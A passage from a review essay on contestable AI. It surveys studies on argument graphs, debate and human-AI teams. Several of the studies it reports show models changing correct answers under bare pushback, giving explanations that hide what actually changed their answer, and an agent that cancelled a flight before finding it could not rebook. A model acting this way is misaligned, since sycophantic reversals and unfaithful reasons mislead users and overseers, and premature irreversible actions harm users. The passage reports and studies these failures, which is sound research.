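*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. The models recognised ambiguity but rarely asked the user to clarify, even though a response that also gave an answer still counted as asking. Similarly, in the reports on contested subjects, models could detect the problem but usually didn't tell the user. Training can improve this. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) rewarded a model for meeting a checklist of what a good clarifying question should cover, and it became more accurate and more efficient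 in conversation, even on unfamiliar subjects.

Guessing does more damage when the model can act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other differs in a single detail that makes acting a mistake. For instance, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 version of a policy, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025. A model scores on a pair only if it carries out the first task and stops or asks on the second, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

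Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5 percent, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50 percent. Some models detected the problem only after taking an action they could not undo. When a user asked them to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed.

### Objections without reasons

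Suppose the commander asks a robot "are you sure?" without giving a reason. The commander may have seen something and not mentioned it, so the robot should check its reasons, state them and ask what prompted the doubt. It should not change its answer because of the question alone. If the robot gave in whenever someone challenged it, its agreement would be worthless, because it would agree whether the commander was right or wrong.

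*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how one Qwen and one Llama model responded to doubt, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and social pressure. The models abandoned correct answers 42 and 43 percent of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5 and 14 percent of the time. At these rates, a model that is right 80 percent of the time at first would be right about 49 percent of the time after being pressured once.

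Repeating a claim can also sway a model, even though repetition, unlike a second independent sensor, adds no evidence. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating a wrong answer once without attributing it to anyone changed a model's answer 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent when the wrong answer came from one named speaker.

Models can also be too easily persuaded by arguments. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models counterarguments without any sign that the user was displeased. The models changed their answers in 17.5 to 97.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. The length of the argument hardly mattered on average. All seven changed their answers more often when told that they had written the counterargument themselves, by about seven percentage points on average, although the argument was no better.

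A model can change its answer for a good reason or a bad one, so how often it does so is a poor measure of its quality as a team member. Huang and Zhang (2026) separated the two kinds of change in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed about 760,000 short conversations with eleven frontier models, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. To measure the effect of pushback, they compared replays containing a question, an answer and one line of pushback with matching replays that left the pushback out. On arithmetic questions, they could check whether each change was an improvement.

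Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when users pushed back. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15 percent to between 70 and 91 percent, and 85 to 94 percent of the reworked replies ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 mostly deferred to the user. When the user stated the opposite answer with some confidence, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one reply it said it was recalculating, showed no working, and gave a new wrong value. A benchmark that counts only changed answers would not distinguish recalculating from deferring.

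Including the derivation also made an answer harder to change, whether it was right or wrong. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full derivation of a correct answer, pushback moved it by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when they gave only the result. A derivation with a deliberate mistake also made the wrong answer it led to harder to change when a user merely disputed that answer. But the model still corrected the faulty derivation in 57 and 38 percent of replies, depending on the form of the dispute, and abandoned the sound one in only 6 and 4 percent.

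### Whether stronger models still need explicit argumentation

If these failures disappear as models improve, formal argumentation would address only a temporary problem. The tests allow some comparisons between weaker and stronger models.

| Measure | Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers when the database is false | GPT-3.5: 36% | GPT-5.1: 32% |
| Exact answers when the text is false | GPT-3.5: 44% | GPT-5.1: 52% |
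| Both accounts given from memory | Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters: 2% | Qwen3.5, 397 billion: 32% |
| Current evidence followed over the model's own trace | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters: 9% | Qwen3, 32 billion: 21% |
| Moral verdicts changed by a user's contrary opinion (lower is better) | Sonnet 4.6: 3 points | Sonnet 5: 26 points |

Larger models clearly remember more, but they are not reliably better at deciding which source to believe. The newer Sonnet gave in much more than the older one, while Opus 5 did not change its answers to the moral questions at all. In AgentAbstain, the ability to abstain was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, so models that improve on ordinary benchmarks may not get better at abstaining.

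Some tests have become too easy for recent models, which solved school mathematics problems with missing quantities so reliably that Huang and colleagues had to write harder ones. Only the test of pushback included Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The evidence on conflicting sources therefore comes from weaker models, and the best current models probably do better.

Someone who thinks formal argumentation is unnecessary can also point out that simple measures fixed many of the failures. These were a new request, a second round of reasoning, a list of conflicts or extra training, and none of them requires an argument graph. Sonnet 4.6 did something close to what a contestable machine should do, at least in arithmetic, where it could check the answer by working it out. These results count strongly against the claim that a machine must have an argument graph.

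It counts less against the claim that a machine should keep track of reasons. Several of the remedies made the model do what an argumentation system does by design, such as recording which source contradicts which claim, listing candidate answers with their grounds, or drawing the conclusion again when the grounds change. A stronger model might do this unprompted, but simply telling today's models to be careful achieved little.

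Language models can also give plausible reasons that did not produce their answers, and greater accuracy would not solve this problem. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, when an inserted answer led a model to change its own, the model usually explained the change with facts about the question and did not mention the insertion. A commander who refuted such reasons might not change the model's answer. If a program computes its answer from recorded arguments, defeating one of them can change the result, but the arguments may still be wrong, particularly if a language model wrote them.

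## Tests of systems that join language models to formal argumentation

Since 2024, researchers have built programs in which a language model writes the arguments and a fixed formula calculates the answer from them. Older argumentation systems needed experts to write their rules by hand, which limited their use. A language model can write arguments on almost any subject, or find them in ordinary text, a task called argument mining. Vasileiou and colleagues report that argument mining used to require a program trained for each task, but a general language model can now do it from a few examples in its prompt.

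Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe a simple version that judges whether a claim is true:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, or skips either if it finds nothing convincing. For a deeper graph, it then does the same for each of those arguments.
2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, based on how well the argument supports or refutes its target and how accurate it is.
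3. A formula combines the scores, starting from the outermost arguments, into a final strength for the claim. The program answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5.
4. A person who disagrees changes a score or adds an argument, and the program recomputes the answer.

These graphs record support as well as attack, as in the exchange between a robot and a person about the corridor, and every argument has a numerical strength. They are known as quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks.

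### The arithmetic

Freedman and colleagues use a formula called DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths of all the supporters of an argument into one number, s, and the strengths of all its attackers into another, a. Strengths v₁ to vₙ combine to

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

which is the rule that turned 0.7 for old age and 0.5 for weight loss into 0.85 in the cancer example. The argument's base score, b, then moves as in the corridor example, to b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least as large as a and to b − b(a − s) if a is larger.

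Suppose the claim is that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough, with a base score of 0.5. The supporter "it is a traditional remedy" has a strength of 0.8, and the attacker "no scientific study has confirmed this" has 0.6. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the program answers "true". A user then attacks the supporter with "many traditional remedies do not work", which has a strength of 0.5. The supporter's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The attacker is now stronger than the supporter, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 and the answer changes to "false".

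The same objection, with the same strength, does not change the answer under another common formula, called quadratic energy. This formula subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths to get x, and moves the base score a fraction x²/(1 + x²) of the way towards 1 if x is positive or towards 0 if x is negative. The claim about milk has a strength of 0.52 before the objection. The objection lowers the supporter's strength to 0.64, which is still above the attacker's 0.6, so the claim ends at 0.501 and the answer remains "true".

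Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument on the claim's side or raising the score of one never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same for an opposing argument never raises it. An argument that attacks an attacker is on the claim's side. Some edits may have no effect. For example, if one supporter already has a strength of 1, further supporters change nothing. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee, in which such edits do have an effect, but the effect may still be too small to change the answer.

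### Whether the answers improve

Freedman and colleagues tested eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, on claims about common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. Each set had 500 claims, half of them true. GPT-4o judged only the medical claims, so there were 22 combinations of model and claim set. These are the average accuracies, with one layer of arguments in the graphs:

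| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model asked "true or false?" | 67.3% |
| Model asked for its confidence in the claim | 66.4% |
| Model asked to reason step by step | 68.9% |
| Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.0% |
| Graph, claim starts at the model's own score for it | 66.7% |

When the claim's starting score is 0.5, only the arguments decide the answer, and the models were about six points less accurate than when they simply answered the question. When the claim started at the model's own score, accuracy was almost the same as when the model stated its confidence without writing arguments. Adding a second layer of arguments changed these averages by about a point. Freedman and colleagues fairly describe the accuracy as comparable to step-by-step reasoning, but there is no sign here that writing out arguments makes a model more accurate.

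More models might supply better arguments. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had three small models each write up to three arguments for or against a claim. They merged the arguments into one graph and had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, score them. On the same three kinds of claim, with each claim's starting score set to 0.5, the merged graphs were right 71.5, 69.5 and 58.0 percent of the time. A majority vote of the three small models, without arguments, was right 72.4, 64.2 and 57.0 percent of the time. The graphs clearly helped only on the questions that need several steps.

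Accuracy rose by about 13 points on average when GPT-4o mini also rated the claim itself on a five-step scale from "true" to "false". Asking for this rating is close to asking the model for the answer, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o mini alone. The merged graph was more accurate than GPT-4o mini alone by 3.5 points on misconceptions and 1 point on multi-step questions, but less accurate by 2.7 points on medical claims. With 500 claims in each set, a difference of 1 point could easily be chance.

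Ng and colleagues also compared their graphs with free debate, in which one small model defended the claim, another opposed it, and GPT-4o mini read the transcript and decided. The best version of the graph beat the best debate in seven of nine comparisons. Debate accuracy depended heavily on which model had which role, ranging from 59 to 84 percent on misconceptions when Llama and Phi were the debaters.

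The best evidence for a gain in accuracy comes from *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), which takes its arguments from documents. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of texts and gives the language model the passages it finds. Each passage becomes an argument with a base score of 0.5. The model labels the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and then labels which passages support or contradict one another. A formula called quadratic energy uses the base scores and these labels to calculate how strongly the claim is supported.

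Zhu and colleagues tested this on health claims, with passages from Wikipedia, and on claims by American presidential candidates, with passages from Reddit discussions, many of them misleading. With ten passages per claim, GPT-4.1 mini gave these results:

| Claims | No passages | Passages in the prompt | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 83.8% | 67.0% | 89.8% |
| Politics | 72.5% | 71.6% | 80.4% |

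Putting passages in the prompt made the model perform worse, much as conflicting search results did in the tests of models without a graph. ArgRAG beat the model without passages by 1.2 to 7.9 points across three models and both sets of claims, and beat the model with passages in its prompt by 9 to 23 points.

Some of that gain probably has little to do with argumentation. Zhu and colleagues also tried a reduced version in which the model labels only how each passage bears on the claim. Every passage then keeps its score of 0.5, so the program answers "true" whenever at least as many passages support the claim as contradict it. This is a vote among the passages, and it already did better than the model without passages. Adding the relations between passages improved accuracy further, especially on the political claims, where the passages conflict most. So the graph earned part of the gain,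 and the rest came from asking the model many small questions and counting the answers. (When the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG asks it for an answer without any, so a few of the successes may be the model's own.)

### Treatments for a brain tumour

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, present ArgEval, a system for choosing among several options rather than judging whether a claim is true or false. They tested it on treatment decisions for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads four clinical guidelines, lists the treatments, and builds one general argument graph for each. Every argument has a condition for when it applies. For example, an argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient's general condition is very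 poor.

For each patient, the model only extracts facts from the case description. The program then deletes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet and uses DF-QuAD to compute a strength for each treatment. Because the model reads the guidelines only once, the whole test used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than asking it about every patient and treatment. One plain model generated 6.6 million tokens, while the versions of ArgEval generated at most 2.3 million.

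The test covered nine treatments and 360 invented patients, who represented every combination of a few ages, tumour locations and other factors. Rules reviewed by an oncologist labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The scoring was lenient because a strength of 0.6 counted as correct for both "recommended" and "maybe recommended".

| Model | Asked directly, with the guidelines | Eight versions of ArgEval |
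|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.8% | 44.3% to 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.3% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

The best version did slightly better than its language model alone, but the worst was wrong more than half the time. The results probably vary so much because an error in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to. Unlike in the tests on claims, letting the model score the treatment itself made the results worse, perhaps because a treatment can be good in general but wrong for a particular patient.

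### Changing the answer

The case for these systems depends more on people being able to contest their outputs than on accuracy. When a person objects to an ordinary language model's answer, the model may recheck its work or simply agree, and the person often cannot tell which. In an argument graph, anyone can see the effect of an edit and recompute it.

Freedman and colleagues describe a claim that their system wrongly judged false because an attacking argument, which contained a fallacy, had a score of 0.9. When they lowered that score to 0.5, the answer became "true". In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user who thinks one study is weak and another strong sets their scores to 0.1 and 0.9. The claim's score then falls to 0.46, so the program rejects it. ArgRAG also lets the user relabel a passage, for instance from contradicting to irrelevant.

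*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) lets users edit arguments in a web page. The user types in a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and sees a tree of boxes. Each box has a slider for its score and buttons to add a supporting or attacking argument. The user can also upload documents, or write a remark in a chat window that the program turns into an argument. The program generates at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overloading people. It is a prototype that handles one yes-or-no question and one user at a time, so a team cannot yet use it together.

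In all these examples, a correction applies to one case, and the system can repeat the mistake in later ones. Edits to ArgEval carry over to other cases, which Dejl and colleagues call global contestability. They examined one patient for whom a version that matched 80.1 percent of the labels had ranked two unsuitable treatments, high-dose radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable drug. The graph for the radiotherapy correctly included the argument that a lower dose suits elderly patients better, but the arguments for the high dose outweighed it. Dejl and colleagues adjusted the scores until the radiotherapy's strength fell just below 0.5.

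For surgery, the graph did contain the right objections, but the program had deleted them because the model had not inferred from "tumour in the thalamus" that they applied. Clearer descriptions of two of the facts to extract fixed this. After the two corrections, the system matched 87.8 percent of the labels across all patients, the same as the plain model.

This is an advantage over correcting a chatbot, but the evidence is a single demonstration. The people who made the corrections had built the system, chose which case to correct, and knew the right answer. Changing scores until the total comes out right also looks more like tuning the system than giving a reason. A clinician's mistaken edit would spread to later patients as easily as a good one. Freedman, Ng, Dejl and their colleagues all leave user studies for future work.

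The proof about the direction of edits doesn't distinguish good objections from bad ones either. A sound objection and an unsound one have the same effect in the formula if both have a strength of 0.5, so the result depends on who sets the strengths.

### Whether the attacks are really attacks

In their graphs, Freedman and colleagues treat whatever the model writes when asked for an attack as an attack. One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model's argument against it begins "Without access to precise historical records" and has a score of 0.7. But a lack of records is a reason to be unsure whether there was a ban, not to think there was none. The same is true of the missing studies on milk and coughs. ASPIC+ would treat such an argument as undercutting, not rebutting. The graphs have only one kind of attack, which pushes the claim towards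 "false", so a system meant to handle incomplete information tends to count missing information as evidence against a claim.

A model that has to label relations between existing texts can also mislabel them. Zhu and colleagues reworded their prompts in three equivalent ways and found that accuracy varied more when the model labelled relations between passages as well as relations to the claim. They also point out that one passage may contain several arguments, even contradictory ones. If a model labels each relation correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will label every relation correctly in only 53 percent of graphs with six relations. Vasileiou and colleagues similarly report that models preparing argumentative essays do well on single steps but worse when the steps are chained together.

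Accuracy scores do not measure how serious this is, because a program can reach the right answer from a graph with wrong arrows. The students in Luxembourg also missed many of the intended attacks, so people are not a perfect standard either.

### What a strength of 0.8 means

Freedman and colleagues prompt the language model for one number that covers both how relevant an argument is to the claim and how true it is. An argument that is certainly true but barely relevant could get 0.5, and so could one that is decisive but doubtful. A user who sees only the number cannot tell whether to challenge the argument's relevance or its truth. Freedman and colleagues argue that people would also disagree about such scores, and that it makes more sense to judge them by whether they lead to correct answers.

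On their own, the model's scores for arguments do not carry much information. They gave 61 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. Zhu and colleagues tried using the search program's scores for how well each passage matched the claim, but got better results by giving every passage a score of 0.5.

The final strength is not a probability, even if every base score is a probability. In the fire door example, suppose the sensors are right 80 percent of the time and each reading is an argument with a strength of 0.8. Under DF-QuAD, a single unopposed reading of "open" gives the claim that the door is open a strength of 0.9. Nine readings of "open" against one of "closed" give it only 0.6, because the nine together count for almost 1 and the single attacker subtracts 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the door is 80 percent likely to be open in the first case and almost certainly open in the second.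 Quadratic energy at least ranks the two cases correctly, with strengths of 0.70 and 0.99.

Both formulas give the answer "open" in both cases, so they would score the same on a test that counts right answers. That may be why Zhu and colleagues found only minor differences in accuracy between three formulas. But the difference between 0.6 and 0.99 matters a great deal to a commander deciding whether the route is worth the risk.

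### Reasons that did not drive the answer

Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful, meaning that they reflect how the system reached its answer. This is true only of the step from the graph to the answer, which is arithmetic. The graph does not show why the model gave one argument 0.85 and another 0.7, and a model that would already judge a claim true may simply give higher scores to the arguments in its favour.

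The problem is greater when the model also scores the claim. In the Kepler example, the supporting argument has a score of 0.85, the attacking argument 0.7, and the claim a final strength of 0.75. If the claim had started at 0.5, DF-QuAD would have raised it to about 0.58. To reach 0.75, the model must have given the claim a starting score of about 0.7, so the arguments added only about 0.05.

Suppose a model assigns a claim an initial score of 0.9, with a supporting argument scored 0.8 and an attacking argument scored 0.2. The claim's final strength is 0.96. If a user completely refutes the supporting argument, the strength falls to 0.72, and the answer is still "true". The user then has nothing left to refute, because the model gave no reason for the 0.9. The user can lower that score too, but doing so overrides the model's judgment without arguing against it.

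Starting every claim at a neutral score of 0.5 ensures that the displayed arguments decide the answer, but in the tests by Freedman and colleagues this lowered accuracy by about six points. The versions that were about as accurate as ordinary prompting got most of that accuracy from a judgement that no argument supported. In ArgEval, however, the versions with a neutral starting score did best. Its arguments came from clinical guidelines, and a good source of arguments may matter more than the formula.

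### Who judges the objection

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, argues that an AI system cannot and should not judge challenges to its own decisions. A challenge may concern facts or norms. In one of his examples, a bank's system refuses a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds a threshold, and the justification is that lending above the threshold would break the bank's policy on responsible lending. The applicant can reply that the bank has the wrong figures, or that a principle of fair lending should override the policy. Diakopoulos thinks that how such a dispute is settled depends mainly on power. Operators can withhold information, delay, or deny responsibility, so people often need courts, the press or an organised group to get an answer.

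One possible reply is that the language models in these systems do not judge their own arguments. In the design that Vasileiou and colleagues propose, a formal program makes the decision, and each argument is linked to the text it came from. The program does not favor the model's answer and treats the user's arguments like any others.

The reply works only up to a point, because the formula requires a strength for the applicant's new argument. If applicants choose the number, any of them can pick one high enough to get the loan. If the language model chooses it, the system is judging a challenge to itself. If a loan officer chooses it, a person is settling the dispute, and the graph is useful as a record of what the dispute is about. The second reply, about fair lending, is even harder to score, because deciding how much fairness should count against bank policy is a moral judgement.

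According to Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, whom Diakopoulos cites, a person who is to overrule a system needs access to the reasons for its output and the authority to act on them. A graph can provide the reasons but not the authority. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, similarly want researchers to pay less attention to contestability as a feature of systems and more to the situation and organisational culture in which people object.

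The objection is weaker for a human-machine team than for a bank. A fire commander or an oncologist has the authority to overrule the machine, and usually wants the same outcome as everyone else on the team. But a team would still have to decide who may edit the graph. In ArgEval, an edit that one doctor makes for one patient also changes the recommendations for other doctors' patients, so a hospital would need someone to check edits before they take effect.

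## Experiments in which people and machines argue before a decision

The researchers who combined language models with argument graphs left user tests for later. Others have measured how often people decide correctly when working with machines that argue, mostly without argument graphs. Their results depend heavily on what they are compared with, because a person who decides better with such a machine than alone may still do worse than the machine alone.

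### Two early tests

John Fox, whose program stored each conclusion with the reasons for it, also developed CAPSULE, a system that helped family doctors choose a drug. Atkinson and colleagues describe how it gave arguments for and against each option, based on the patient's stated preferences, earlier bad reactions, possible interactions with other drugs, and cost.

In *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, Walton, Gierl and Yudkin (1997) asked 42 family doctors to prescribe for 36 simulated cases built from real consultations. The doctors came from a random sample of 50 invited from one part of Oxfordshire. They worked with three levels of support: an alphabetical list of drugs, a list of preferred drugs, and the preferred list with reasons. Doctors prescribed better with the preferred list than with the alphabetical one, but adding the reasons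 made little further difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the recommendations themselves. CAPSULE presented arguments but did not hold a dialogue with the doctor.

Azhar and Sklar, two of the researchers who argued in 2013 for robots that can talk problems over, later built such a robot and tested it in a treasure hunt game. In one mode, the person chose a plan and the robot carried it out. In the other, the two tried to agree on the plan through persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking dialogues. The robot could volunteer what it knew only in the second mode, so an advantage for that mode could come from shared information and not from the exchange of reasons. Separating the two effects would require a third mode, in which the robot reports its information but does not argue.

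### Two models argue and a person decides

In 2018 researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides which is right. A commander who gets contradictory reports from two robots is in much the same position as the judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological subjects, and each question had one true and one false statement. One question concerns American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market. The false statement is that the United States paid for exploratory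 research and gave up when the idea proved unviable.

The participants first said what they believed about the general subject, such as whether anyone had built a working supersonic aircraft. About half were wrong, and the researchers had written each false statement to fit that wrong belief. The participants then chose between a true statement and a false one and rated their confidence. One group read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each. Another group talked to a single copy, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, true or false. Both groups then chose again. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject.

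| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model argues | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 18 | 16 |
| Two models debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 45 (50.6%) | 52 (58.4%) | 11 | 18 |

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with the debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small fall with the single model was not. As the last two columns show, the debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who had started out wrong (35 percent), which was no better than the single model's 16 of 39 (41 percent). But only 4 of the 38 people who had started out right switched to a wrong answer after the debate, compared with 18 of 41 after the single model. An opposing speaker seems mainly to keep people who are already right from changing their answers. The single model also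 raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they had become slightly less accurate.

The debate group started below the 50 percent that people would get by guessing between two statements. People with the wrong general belief chose the true statement 20 percent of the time before the debate and 44 percent afterwards, still worse than guessing. If all 92 people had guessed at random, 53 or more would have been right about 9 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the debate improved people's answers, but weak evidence that it made them reliable.

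Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people who answered a different question after the debate did about as well (58.4 percent) as those who answered the same one (57.6 percent). The data do not establish this, because the first group's rise from 50.6 percent was not significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests) and the range of plausible values for its final accuracy, 49 to 67 percent, includes chance. With about 90 people in each group, the true difference between the groups could also be more than 13 points either way.

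The highest scores came from voting. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three after the experiment, and weighted each vote by the voter's stated confidence. These groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent after it, compared with 43.1 and 62.5 percent when votes counted equally. The voters had not yet spoken to one another, so arithmetic can explain much of the gain. Across the conditions that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after the debate. If three such people make independent errors, their majority is right 63 percent of the time. Majority voting raises accuracy when individuals are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time, which is also why the groups started so low.

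Taking part in a discussion did not help. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. In another, 105 people each discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which was not significant. Groups gained far more from discussion on the card-selection task, where anyone who saw the answer could prove it to the others, while nobody in these groups could prove what American aviation policy had been.

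People's confidence after the debate helped indicate whether they were right. In the groups that read a debate and then answered alone or discussed it with other people, those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74 percent of the time. A team could act on high-confidence judgments and look for more evidence when confidence is lower.

Language models gained little from debates when they acted as judges. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. In discussion, panels of three copies of the same model tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. Among judges in the minority, 25.8 percent of those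 who held the right answer gave it up, while 17.7 percent of those who held a wrong answer corrected it. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-member mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

The results for people agree with those of an earlier study of claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o, and the judges could question them between rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with the single adviser. The advantage of debate was large for people with mainstream views, who became less accurate with the single adviser. For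 sceptics it was about five points and not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues also measured whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always saying "50 percent" scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates. After talking to one adviser they scored 0.335, worse than if they had always said "50 percent."

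### Discussing a disagreement point by point

In both debate experiments, the researchers assigned the positions that the models argued for, and nothing a person said could change those positions. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which either the person or the machine can change position. The task was to predict whether an applicant would get a place on a graduate course. The person first states how much each part of the profile, such as grades or country, raises or lowers the applicant's chances. The machine then shows its own figures, and the two discuss any point where they differ. A prediction model trained on admissions data supplies the figures, and a language model conducts the conversation.

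After each discussion the machine updates its opinion on that point with a weighted average:

new opinion = [(1 − U) × machine's opinion + S × person's opinion] / (1 − U + S)

Here U is the machine's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, which the system scores. Suppose the machine estimates that an applicant's grades add 20 points to the chance of admission, the person thinks they subtract 10, and U is 0.2. If the person's argument scores 0.8, the two opinions have equal weight and the machine's estimate moves to +5. If it scores 0.2, the estimate moves only to +14. A bare "I disagree" with a score of zero changes nothing, whereas many language models change their answers when users push back. But as in the argument graphs with numerical strengths, an unsound argument counts as much as a sound one with the same score.

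Ma and colleagues compared three groups totaling 153 people. One used this system to discuss disagreements with the machine, one got the machine's prediction with a standard explanation of which features contributed to it, and one worked alone. The discussion group was right 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for the explanation group. The group that worked alone scored between the two, but not significantly below the discussion group.

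Discussion mainly made people more sceptical of the machine. When the machine was wrong, 47 percent of decisions in the discussion group followed it, against 65 percent in the explanation group. When it was right, the two groups failed to use its advice about equally often (32 and 29 percent). This is a desirable pattern, but each person judged only four applicants, so the 7.4-point gain in accuracy amounts to about a third of one decision per person. The researchers had also picked hard cases, on which the machine was right only half the time. Scepticism does little harm with such a machine, and the study cannot show whether discussion would also lead people to reject the advice of a good one.

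### Whether the team beats its better member

A study that compares a human-machine team only with people working alone can make almost any competent machine look useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples.

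People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperforms about 70 percent of those working alone. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found 0.64 and −0.23 for the same comparisons. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern does not depend on one generation of systems.

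*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a typical example of the loss from the earlier meta-analysis. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. The team was therefore 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

The negative figure rests on less evidence than the positive one, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular team. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

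Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance most where it outperformed them, as one would expect if people gained mainly by deferring to it. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone. Results tended to be better on both comparisons when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues did not vary these features themselves, so the associations may have other causes.

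*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a similar pattern in the earlier meta-analysis. Combining people with AI tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As machines improve, they will be better than people at more tasks, and on those tasks a person who argues with the machine is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

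*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a more positive result. People solved 16 to 24 percentage points more problems when they worked with a language model in conversation. They gained even from a model that scored below the typical person, and on problems that the model could not solve alone. This does not contradict the meta-analysis, because "synergy" here means the gain over the person alone. Copying the model's answers cannot explain the gain on problems it got wrong, so the conversation must have contributed something else. Only the people adapted to their partner.

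### Machines that out-argue people

An exchange of arguments can fail because one side argues much better than the other. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader who tried to change that rating, and rated the policy again. The persuaders were AI models, ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, or elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

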